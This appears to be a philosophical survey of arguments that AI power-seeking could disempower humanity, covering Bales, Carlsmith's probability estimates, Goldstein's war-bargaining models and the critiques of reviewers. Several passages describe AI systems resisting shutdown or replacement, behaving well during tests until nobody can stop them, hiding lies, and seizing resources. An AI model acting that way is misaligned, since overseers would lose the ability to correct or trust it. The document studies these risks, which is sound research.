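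Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement don't always occur together. If an AI guardian kept everyone comfortable but nobody could dismiss it, it would dominate people without incapacitating them. If AI systems bought up most of the world's farmland, they could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. A human dictator who used AI to rule the world would dominate nearly everyone without disenfranchising humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

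*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) draws on these distinctions to define a takeover catastrophe, which it contrasts with the danger of a few humans using well-aligned AI to gain unparalleled power. But it counts losing the capacity to lead flourishing lives as a form of disenfranchisement, whereas Bales would call it incapacitation. The difference matters because people could lose their say over civilisation and still live well.

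Domination is the easiest of the three to establish, at least on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party can dominate another without interfering. If AI systems become as powerful as Bales assumes, they could probably control humans whenever they wanted to, and humans couldn't make them take human interests into account. On Pettit's view, that is domination unless the AI systems set up institutions to restrain one another. Bales therefore focuses on whether AI systems would actually exercise such control, which is harder to show and much closer to what people fear.

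Some researchers use "disempowerment" differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies it in individual conversations between people and AI assistants, and defines it by outcomes, not capacities. Under this definition, an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower the user, even if the user remains fully able to judge. Frequent cases of this would be worrying, but they wouldn't show that humans were losing power in any of Bales's three senses.

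### Control for labour or safety

Bales shows that the short argument from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it confuses the two concepts. Bales then offers two better arguments. The first one tries to show that AI systems would seek power over humans as a means to power-to:

1. AI systems will seek and acquire power-to.
2. Power over humans helps with this, because humans can do useful work and because free humans might shut a system down or build a rival to it.
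3. So AI systems might seek and acquire power over humans.
4. They would use this power for their own ends.
5. So they would dominate humans.

The last step depends on what makes power illegitimate. On one view, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. An AI system that hired people to further its own goals would then dominate them, however well it paid. On another view, power over people is not domination if they in fact benefit, so the well-paid workers might not be dominated. Bales prefers the first view, but it also seems to imply that an ordinary company dominates its staff if it has power over them and employs them only for profit. Domination in that sense may be objectionable without being close to a catastrophe.

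It doesn't yet follow that humans would be incapacitated, either. A job with an AI employer could leave someone better able to build a good life. An AI system might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies away from humans to protect itself from them, as governments already do.

Bales thinks the danger is much greater if some AI systems have broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long times and large scales. For a stock-trading system, one such goal would be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A narrowly-scoped goal would be to say, within the next minute, whether a particular trade was a good idea. A system with the first goal could always use more human labour, so it might make people work as hard as they could. It might also repress them to prevent even minor interference, since any interference could cost it some money.

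The same difference matters for disenfranchisement. A system that only has to give advice within a minute has no use for control over civilisation, while one whose goal is to make money forever has reason to direct as much of civilisation as it can towards that end.

A system with a modest goal can still behave like one with an unlimited goal. Suppose a system wants only to win one game of chess, but would do anything to raise its chance of winning from 99.99% to 99.999%. Bales doesn't count such a goal as narrowly scoped. The safety of narrow goals therefore depends both on the goals being modest and on systems ignoring tiny improvements in their odds.

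Systems with narrow goals could also disempower humans. If taking over the world were easy enough, a coalition of them might sign a binding contract to do it and then use their control to achieve every member's goals. Or many systems could each exercise a little power over humans, with a large combined effect. Bales mentions both possibilities but leaves them aside, because the first requires strong assumptions about how well AI systems coordinate and the second would need a separate study. Leaving out the second seems more serious, since companies are already deploying AI systems in large numbers.

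### A middle range of capability

The argument also works only if AI systems are neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system can't get power over humans, and a very strong one may have no reason to seek it, because it can do any job better than they can and they pose no threat to it. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone.

If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, since any system strong enough to control humanity might already be too strong to need human workers or fear human resistance. One reason to think it exists is that a system's abilities can be uneven. A system could be good enough at hacking and persuasion to seize power but still need people to repair its power stations.

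*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) divides AI systems into low-power, moderate-power and high-power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, while high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein expect the moderate-power range to be very wide and to cover most of the systems that matter in the short and medium term.

A system passing through the zone might disempower humans only for a while. It might control people while it needed them and leave them alone once it didn't, especially if its goals were narrow. This would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent.

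### Force or trade

The first argument is most straightforward if force is the best way to get work out of humans and stop them from being a threat. Bales doubts that it always would be. Countries sometimes go to war for what other countries produce, but they often trade for it, because war is expensive even for the winner. Trade may also make the other party less of a threat, since a war would disrupt it. (The evidence on this is mixed. Bales cites a study suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, by making a country less dependent on any one of them.)

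An AI system that attacked humans would also risk retaliation. Humans could use the AI systems they still controlled and might ally with some of the attacker's rivals.

The requirement that force beats trade is in tension with the Goldilocks zone. In that zone humans are still useful and dangerous, which are the main reasons to trade with them. Bales notices the connection but leaves open how the two premises interact.

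Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses a standard model of war in which two parties divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes what is left after the war destroys a share d of the pot. If the AI side wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. These add up to only 1 − d, so there is always a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Any deal that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both.

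The model assumes that the two sides agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both assumptions are especially likely to fail between humans and AI, because the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from and AI capabilities are hard to measure. Suppose the AI side in the example thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while humans still think it is 50%. The AI side wants at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pot, and humans want at least 0.4. These shares add up to 1.04, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

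Deals are also hard to keep if AI systems are rapidly getting stronger. Suppose there are two pots, each worth 1, with one available now and one later. The winner of a war today gets both, less 20%. Humans have a 90% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance later. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot today. Later, the AI side will fight rather than accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the second pot, which leaves humans at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, so they do better by attacking today. The AI side may expect this and attack first.

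The numbers are invented, but they show that fear of what the other side will do later can cause conflict even if AI systems don't prefer force to trade. Goldstein adds that a compromise over an off-switch is unusually difficult because an AI system that agrees to one becomes weaker in any later dispute.

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict between humans and AI systems more likely. AI systems can't own anything or make enforceable contracts, so they have no lawful way to pursue their own goals by trading. If a system shared 40% of a company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, and the law would support the company. The system therefore has reason to resist, and other people have reason to help the company stop it. They argue that the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other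 does, although both would be better off at peace.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harms. A right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't be credible either, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which humans trade computing power for a cancer drug. The hope is that both sides would come to value the future gains from billions of such deals more than anything they could win by fighting.

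Humans might have something to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 100 units of research or cook 20 meals, while a human can do 1 unit of research or cook 2 meals. The AI system gives up 5 units of research for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a unit. The system therefore gains by trading the human anything less than 5 units of research for a meal. This is an example of comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein think could keep humans valuable to AI systems for much longer than many people expect.

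However, comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking what humans own. Humans need land and energy, and an AI system might get more from using these itself than from buying anything humans could make with them. A patient system would value a long future of trade, but it would also value lasting control of everything humans own.

Peace may also leave humans with little. In the model of war, if the AI side has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the pot, it will accept no less than about 98%, leaving humans with at most about 2%. Bales makes a related point about trade, noting that critics accuse both the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank, and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic relationships to gain power over poorer countries. Trade complicates the first argument but doesn't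 rule out its conclusion.

### Harm without control

In Bales's second argument, AI systems gain power to bring about outcomes, and humans lose power because of how the systems gain or use theirs. The systems don't need to control anyone for this to happen.

A system might steal resources because that is easier than producing them, or use up the deposits that are easiest to reach. Once it has the power to bring about outcomes, it might make the world harder for humans to live in. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz observed that a person who plants trees or poisons forests "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow".

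This argument leads most directly to incapacitation, and it again relies on broadly-scoped goals, since a system that soon has enough would probably leave most resources alone. A great many such systems could still use up the world's resources together. Bales points out that nobody has established that AI systems will have goals broad enough to make them take nearly everything.

The second argument doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, or on force being a better way than trade to get human labour. A system might take what humans need even if humans were neither useful nor a threat to it. Greater capability weakens the first argument but may strengthen the second, because a system that gets nothing from humans has one less reason to avoid harming them. Someone who expects AI to far exceed human abilities should therefore rely mainly on the second argument, which makes the scope of AI systems'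 goals more important.

Domination can also follow under the second argument, but only if AI systems use what they have gained to get control over humans, which they would do for the reasons in the first argument. Disenfranchisement can follow in the same way, or because AI systems leave humans too few resources to build a civilisation worth having. A much milder outcome is also possible.

### Keeping Earth and losing the galaxy

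Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans run their own affairs and may live very well, but they have no say over nearly everything the AI civilisation does. They are disenfranchised without being incapacitated, and the AI systems need not give them any orders.

AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about human flourishing and autonomy. Or they might be entirely selfish but unwilling to risk a war with humans who have very destructive weapons and could still retaliate after a first attack. Earth would be a tiny part of what the systems could have, so taking it might not be worth that risk.

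Whether humans have lost anything depends on the baseline. Compared with today, they would have at least as much control over their own planet, and they don't control the galaxy now. But Bales defines disenfranchisement as losing influence that humanity would otherwise have had. If humans would otherwise have settled the galaxy themselves, they have lost almost all of that influence. The size of the total being divided also matters, since a deal that left humans with 2% of Earth would be a disaster, while 2% of the Milky Way is billions of stars.

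It is also unclear whether this would be an existential catastrophe. According to Bales, we would need to consider whether the AI systems' civilisation was morally desirable, and whether morality demands that we devote as many resources as possible to doing good. If the AI systems filled the galaxy with paperclips, the loss would be enormous to someone who hoped for trillions of happy lives there, but might be small to someone who mainly wants people on Earth to live well and govern themselves.

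*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a worse case, in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation, possibly including any say over what happens on Earth. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost this influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a country that lets AI run its tax office hasn't disempowered its citizens if they can still vote to change the arrangement.

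### What the words "over humans" add

Some writers specify power over humans in the power-seeking premise itself. Thorstad, following a later version of Carlsmith's argument, describes misaligned systems as seeking "power over humans". Tarsney says researchers worry that AI agents will pursue "power over humanity" because power is useful for many goals, although Tarsney's own definitions of power don't mention humans.

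This wording makes it much easier to establish domination. If AI systems seek power over humans and get it, we need to add only that the power is illegitimate. The wording does less to establish the other two kinds of disempowerment. An AI manager that wants to stop its ten employees from resigning is seeking power over humans, but it isn't trying to incapacitate them and doesn't threaten humanity's influence over civilisation. To establish those kinds of disempowerment, we would also have to specify in the premise how many people the systems want to control and how completely, or add broadly-scoped goals to the argument.

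The premise is harder to defend when it is limited to power over humans. The usual observations about money, energy and survival support the claim that AI systems will seek power to bring about outcomes. They support a claim about power over humans only when humans are useful or threatening to a system, and when controlling them is better than the alternatives, such as relying on robots or staying out of people's way. The threat from humans seems the better reason to expect systems to seek control over them, because a system may stop needing human labour once it has good enough machines. But a system may only need to control a few people or technologies to be safe from humans.

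The wording also doesn't cover Bales's second argument. A system that covers the world's farmland with solar panels isn't trying to get humans to do anything. Such a system could probably also force humans to obey it, and so would have power over them in Morriss's sense, but the premise is about what AI systems will seek, and this system doesn't seek control over anyone. Someone who adopts the wording would therefore need a separate premise for systems that neither need human help nor see humans as a threat.

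*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further and argues that humans could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". Its central claim, as quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that this would happen mainly because machines became more competitive than humans in almost every role, including work and decision-making. In the paper's most extreme scenario, states that no longer need their citizens come to treat them as threats or inconveniences. In Bales's terms, people would first lose their say over civilisation, and the state might then dominate them.

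This is a reason to worry about human disempowerment, but it isn't evidence for the power-seeking premise, since it could happen even if no AI system sought power. It also casts doubt on the comforting thought that very capable AI systems with no use for human labour would have no reason to control us. Our usefulness gives others a reason to control us, but also to keep us alive and listen to what we want.

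## Carlsmith's practical and high-impact power-seeking

Carlsmith states the power-seeking premise as a forecast that, by 2070, some AI systems will actually seek power in ways their designers didn't intend, and will do enormous damage. The forecast depends on definitions that specify what kind of system seeks power, what fault causes it to do so, and in which circumstances.

### Capable systems that plan

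Carlsmith limits the argument to systems with three properties, and calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

- Advanced capability: the system is better than the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses a model of the world to make plans for achieving them, and carries the plans out.
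- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is fairly accurate about what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

Without advanced capability, an attempt to gain power would be easy to stop. Instrumental convergence applies only to a system that chooses means to its ends, which requires agentic planning, and that can recognize power as one of those means, which requires strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans very well, but its model covers only the Go board, so it can't predict what would happen if it had more computers.

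These conditions are fairly weak. Unlike Gallow's Sia and Tarsney's random agents, an APS system doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Its objectives needn't be simple, long-term or constant, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. It doesn't need to match humans at everything, and Carlsmith accepts that some APS systems might not threaten anyone. The weak conditions make it easier to believe that people will build APS systems, but harder to show that these systems will overpower us.

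Ben Garfinkel, an AI researcher who reviewed a draft, proposed defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. His proposal appears in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked. Carlsmith replied that this definition would include a system that only describes plans and never acts on them. He also wanted to include systems that could gain a lot of power in the world of 2021 but not in a future world with better defences, which Garfinkel's definition would leave out. But he liked Garfinkel's description of the developers' problem, which is to build systems that can work out how to seize power and choose not to.

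### What makes power-seeking misaligned

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives. Suppose designers want a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. This behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since the system was trying to do what its designers wanted and wasn't good enough at it. If the system made money by hacking into other traders' accounts, it would be misaligned, because its objective would have left out something its designers cared about.

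Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a system that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but people can notice the problem and replace the system. The behaviour would become misaligned power-seeking if the system hacked into other computers to help it plan the supply, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

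The restriction to misaligned power-seeking leaves out ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. It also leaves out AI systems that help a dictator take over a country because the dictator told them to.

One awkward case is a developer who expects a system to seek power and doesn't want it to, but deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, while admitting that this "isn't particularly principled". The choice affects his forecast because he thinks some developers will knowingly take such risks.

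### Possible inputs and actual inputs

A system that never seeks power in the situations it encounters might still do so in others. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment, and defines a version of each that concerns only power-seeking (PS).

| | On every physically possible input | On the inputs it actually receives |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned behaviour | Fully aligned | Practically aligned |
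| No misaligned power-seeking | Fully PS-aligned | Practically PS-aligned |

An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use, such as a text prompt. Tampering with the system's neural network doesn't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could turn him into a traitor. Physically possible inputs include very unlikely ones, in the same sense that a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning could all hit the same bridge in Indiana at once.

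Full alignment is demanding, but it doesn't require a system to share all our values. A house-cleaning robot that knows nothing about its owner's politics could be fully aligned if it shut itself down or asked for help whenever it faced something its designers hadn't planned for.

Practical PS-alignment is the easiest of the four standards to meet, so a system that fails it fails all of them. A practically PS-misaligned system will, at some point in its actual use, seek power because of a flaw in its objectives. Saying this about a system is much closer to what an argument for catastrophe requires than saying what the system would do in some imaginable situation.

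The stricter premise is also harder to establish. Carlsmith's own version of instrumental convergence is about full alignment. It holds that if an APS system isn't fully aligned and sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that it isn't fully PS-aligned either. That conclusion is modest, because it is true if there is even one physically possible situation in which the system would seek power. Almost all humans would fail the same test. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Gallow's lack of interest in becoming a billionaire is therefore compatible with this version of the thesis, but it is a reason to doubt that we can learn much from the thesis about what systems will do in the situations they actually face.

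Carlsmith fills the gap with an argument about deployment. Suppose scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and give them food and entertainment for designing vaccines or planning election campaigns. The chimpanzees cooperate only because they are rewarded. Then a pandemic starts, a candidate falls behind in the polls, and more people want the chimpanzees' help. As their influence grows, some of them get an opportunity to do better by seizing power. This happens only because their inputs have changed, without any change in their objectives.

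Developers could try to avoid this by testing systems in many situations first. But if a system wants the influence that deployment would bring, and understands what its testers are looking for, it has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. (Carlsmith later gave a fuller account of the incentives that would lead a system to seek power.)

### The toy car and the exploding trousers

Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument, and gave the example of a toy car that learns from human feedback. The car can turn its engine on or leave it off. If it turns the engine on, it can then choose from many speeds, so turning it on is best for the vast majority of its possible goals. But if people want the engine off and penalise the car whenever it starts, it will soon learn to leave the engine off. Adding more speeds makes turning the engine on useful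 for even more goals, but doesn't make it any harder for the car to learn to leave it off. Thorstad made a similar point using the example of giving more opportunities for crime to someone who doesn't want to commit any.

The car can't plan, and Garfinkel is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that planning makes a system much more dangerous. A system that learned world conquest by trial and error would presumably make clumsy attempts first, which people would see and penalise. A system that can plan could make those mistakes in its own model of the world instead.

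Carlsmith replied that he worries mainly about people rewarding good behaviour that has bad motives, rather than openly bad behaviour. For example, early in training an AI scientist might come to want knowledge above all else, realise that it will learn more in the long run if it behaves well until nobody can stop it, and then score well for the rest of its training. But Carlsmith accepts that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and that it is uncertain whether training would produce such an objective.

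Garfinkel also questioned Carlsmith's comparison with aircraft. Carlsmith had argued that it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely, so we should expect safety problems with AI systems too. Garfinkel replied that some failures are much less natural than others. It would be easy to make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions. Garfinkel considered it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding trousers. Carlsmith answered that it is natural for strategically aware planners to seek power, and that if this is wrong, "things are really looking up".

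### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Given the earlier premises | Together with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to develop practically PS-aligned APS systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
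| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and suggests adding a point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. He cautions against putting much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without breaking the new figure down by premise.

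Carlsmith made the original estimates in 2021, when he thought that AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so the chance that people will be both able and willing to build APS systems looks much higher than 52%. If we set it at 100% and keep his other estimates, the overall probability is 9.9%.

The other numbers probably shouldn't stay the same, though. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gives a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and thinks humanity's odds would be much better if the most advanced systems arrived after that date. On this view, evidence that these systems will arrive early also makes the later premises more likely, because there would be less time to learn how to align them.

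### A trillion dollars of damage

Premise 4, Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking premise, is that some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they seek power because of problems with their objectives, and that the impact will be high. Carlsmith's example of a high impact is the systems together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than the roughly $770 billion cost of Chernobyl, but a small part of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States by one estimate.

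The threshold stops trivial cases from making the premise true. If a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, the system has sought power, but nothing much follows. Because the premise counts the damage collectively, it doesn't require any one system to be very dangerous. A thousand systems that each did a little over a billion dollars of damage would be enough. (How many systems "some" has to mean is a separate question.)

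Carlsmith gives this premise 65% mainly because he expects many different people to be in a position to deploy APS systems. Some will be careless, some will want a profit and some will be afraid of falling behind a rival, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Small risks can add up. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster this large, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The risks wouldn't really be independent, since the developers might all use the same safety methods, which might work for all of them or for none.

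Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt the premise. He expects smaller failures to give us warning, and he thinks the systems may be too limited to do so much harm. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost trillions of dollars.

However, damage is a poor measure of power. AI systems could steal a trillion dollars through millions of small frauds and lose all of it when people shut them down. A system could also gain influence peacefully by selling things people want, which Carlsmith thinks could be a central route to power. It might then do little damage until it was too late to stop it. Carlsmith points out that practically any catastrophe would eventually involve a trillion dollars of damage, so the threshold doesn't rule out any route to catastrophe, but it also includes many disasters that never come close to one.

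The premise isn't limited to seeking power over humans, either, although the version in the summary at the start of Carlsmith's report is. The broader wording also covers Bales's second route to disempowerment, which is harm without control.

### From damage to disempowerment

Humans could suffer a trillion dollars of damage and stay firmly in charge, so the argument depends mostly on its fifth premise to reach disempowerment. Carlsmith gives that premise a 40% probability, and remarks that there is a very big difference between the damage in premise 4 and the complete disempowerment of humanity.

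This premise doesn't require a single AI system to rule the world. No individual human or institution rules the world now, but chimpanzees still have very little power compared with us. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position.

Garfinkel found it hard to give the premise a probability without knowing which outcomes would count. Human extinction obviously would, and so would an AI government that imprisoned everyone. A less clear case is a benign AI dictator who cared about human welfare and left people as free as they are now, but refused to step down. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans can still direct a great many resources as they like. He did want to include futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack resources and opportunities they could otherwise have had, especially on a cosmic scale. In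 Bales's terms, this is mostly disenfranchisement. Counting these futures makes premise 5 easier to satisfy, since AI systems that took the galaxy and left us Earth might qualify, but it should also make us less sure of the 95% for premise 6.

Garfinkel also asked whether humans would lose power gradually or in one disaster. Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities. In one, a group of AI systems gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within a short period, say less than five years, without coordinating a rebellion. He was more hopeful about slower versions because people would have time to notice and respond.

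Carlsmith supports the fifth premise mainly by arguing that people might fail to correct the problem. Systems could use stolen money, hacked computers, automated factories and human helpers to gain more power, but he also lists these to show how much a system would need and how many defences it might face. Early failures would be warnings, but he gives three reasons why they might not be enough.

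1. People might fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the objective behind it. Punishing a system for lying could teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect.
2. More capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so visible failures might become rarer even if the systems were no better aligned.
3. Some developers might carry on despite the warnings, and put pressure on more careful developers to do the same.

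Carlsmith cites climate change as a case where warnings weren't enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. By contrast, accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and governments and scientists have largely avoided human cloning.

Soares disagrees about how often warnings will occur and what effect they will have. He thinks AI systems will rarely be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because a small improvement in the quality of a system's thinking can greatly increase what it can do. He compares this to the difference between what six-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds could do with a million hours of work. If systems go from being able to do that much damage to being able to kill everyone in a weekend, there may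 be no warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise so that the two outcomes were more closely correlated.

However, a narrow range doesn't by itself make catastrophe more likely. On Carlsmith's numbers, of 100 possible futures in which premises 1 to 3 hold, 65 have a trillion dollars of damage. Humanity loses power in 26 of those and recovers in the other 39. Suppose the range is so narrow that only 4 of these 39 remain.

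- If the other 35 turn into futures in which humanity loses power, the fifth premise rises to 61/65, or 94%, and the risk more than doubles.
- If they turn into futures in which no system does a trillion dollars of damage, the fifth premise still rises, to 26/30 or 87%. But premise 4 falls from 65% to 30%, and humanity loses power in 26 futures, exactly as before.

Soares needs something closer to the first result, and the 95% he gives each of the two premises reflects that. He expects society to waste any warnings it gets, since a pandemic that cost something like $10 trillion didn't lead governments to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage. He thought that if a rogue AI tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon and killed 50 million people, this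 could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it too specific an outcome to expect.

Reviewers' estimates of the fifth premise ranged from less than 1% to 95%, with Garfinkel at 30%. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave the fourth premise 25% and the fifth 5%. Multiplied together, these give about 1%, compared with 26% on Carlsmith's numbers. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had, so they mainly disagreed with him about what happens once people have reason to deploy misaligned systems, and their arguments didn't change his mind much.

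### Splitting the argument into stages

Soares also objects to the method. People don't like to sound too sure, so they tend to give each step of an argument a moderate probability, and the product shrinks with each added step. At 50% per step, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it comes mostly from how Carlsmith divided up the argument.

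Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is difficult to imagine this properly. If the first few premises are all true, the causes, such as very rapid progress or incompetent governments, will often make the later ones likely too. Soares therefore thinks that the probabilities should become more extreme towards the end. He doesn't claim to avoid the difficulty himself, and his own estimates give 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

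Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and added a version of the argument with only three premises:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. It will be much harder to build practically PS-aligned systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed systems that are practically PS-misaligned will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

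The product is 4.6%, close to the original. But Carlsmith deliberately kept his estimates consistent, so the agreement doesn't independently support either number. He also restated the argument as a case for survival, which gives about 95%. Soares replied that this makes things look better only because humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. One could equally list several things that all have to go right. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), its probability would be 22.5%.

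Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one of these things went wrong, so the list overstates the danger unless all three are necessary. By contrast, he thinks almost every story of catastrophe from power-seeking does involve his own premises. Some arguments do have many parts. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should multiply several small probabilities. The premises should follow the argument's real divisions, and if one underlying cause would make several premises true together, that cause should be a premise itself.

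This seems a good defence of using several premises, but it doesn't show that 40% is right for the fifth. The three-premise version drops the trillion-dollar threshold, so it doesn't need that number. But a system can count as practically PS-misaligned for making one unauthorised backup of itself, so the 20% then has to cover everything between that backup and the end of human control.

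## Power sought to the point of human disempowerment

Much of the doubt about Carlsmith's argument concerns the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control. Thorstad builds that step into the power-seeking premise itself, in order to criticise the resulting claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

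The claim is about how much power agents seek, so it could be true even if every attempt failed. It also doesn't require any agent to want humans to lose power. A system that tried to cover the world's farmland with solar panels would count, because humans would lose power if it succeeded. The claim therefore covers cases where agents harm humans without controlling them, which the phrase "power over humans" leaves out. To conclude that humans will be disempowered, we need to add only that people will build such agents and that some of them will succeed.

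### A salary, a bank and the world

Thorstad thinks the argument from power-seeking needs a claim this strong because weaker ones, such as his Goal Pursuit, leave open how much power agents will pursue. Most people pursue money, which is a form of power. Far fewer pursue great power at serious cost to others, for example by robbing a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because the attempt would probably fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing.

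An employee who wants a salary, a robber and a would-be dictator all seek power. If we know only that an agent is likely to seek power, we can't tell which of them it would resemble, and an argument for catastrophe requires it to resemble the dictator. Evidence that AI systems want the equivalent of a salary, such as more computing time for their work, supports only a form of the power-seeking premise that poses no threat to humanity.

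The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose 2024 version of the argument is among those Thorstad criticizes, responds to the comparison with humans by arguing that no single person can disempower the rest of humanity, so we haven't seen what people would do if they could. Dung thinks some would do it, while others would hold back because they care about other people and are in that sense "aligned" with the rest of humanity. On this view, the human case gives no reason for reassurance about misaligned AI systems.

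Concern for others is only part of what keeps people from seeking to rule the world. Dung mentions that some people dislike being the centre of attention. Human motives are mixed, and almost any of them could put someone off ruling the world. Dung replies that if AI systems had equally mixed motives, we couldn't predict their goals at all, which would not be a reason to expect friendly ones. He also suspects that reinforcement learning will produce systems with less mixed motives than ours, since the reward seems to determine a system's final goal. In later work, Turner disputes this last claim, arguing that a network trained with rewards needn't have reward as its goal.

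### The argument from misalignment

One of the most common informal cases for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment:

1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI systems.
2. Misaligned systems would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things that far.

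Defenders of the argument define misalignment in different ways. Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Dung calls a system misaligned if its goals don't match the ones its designers want it to have. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective".

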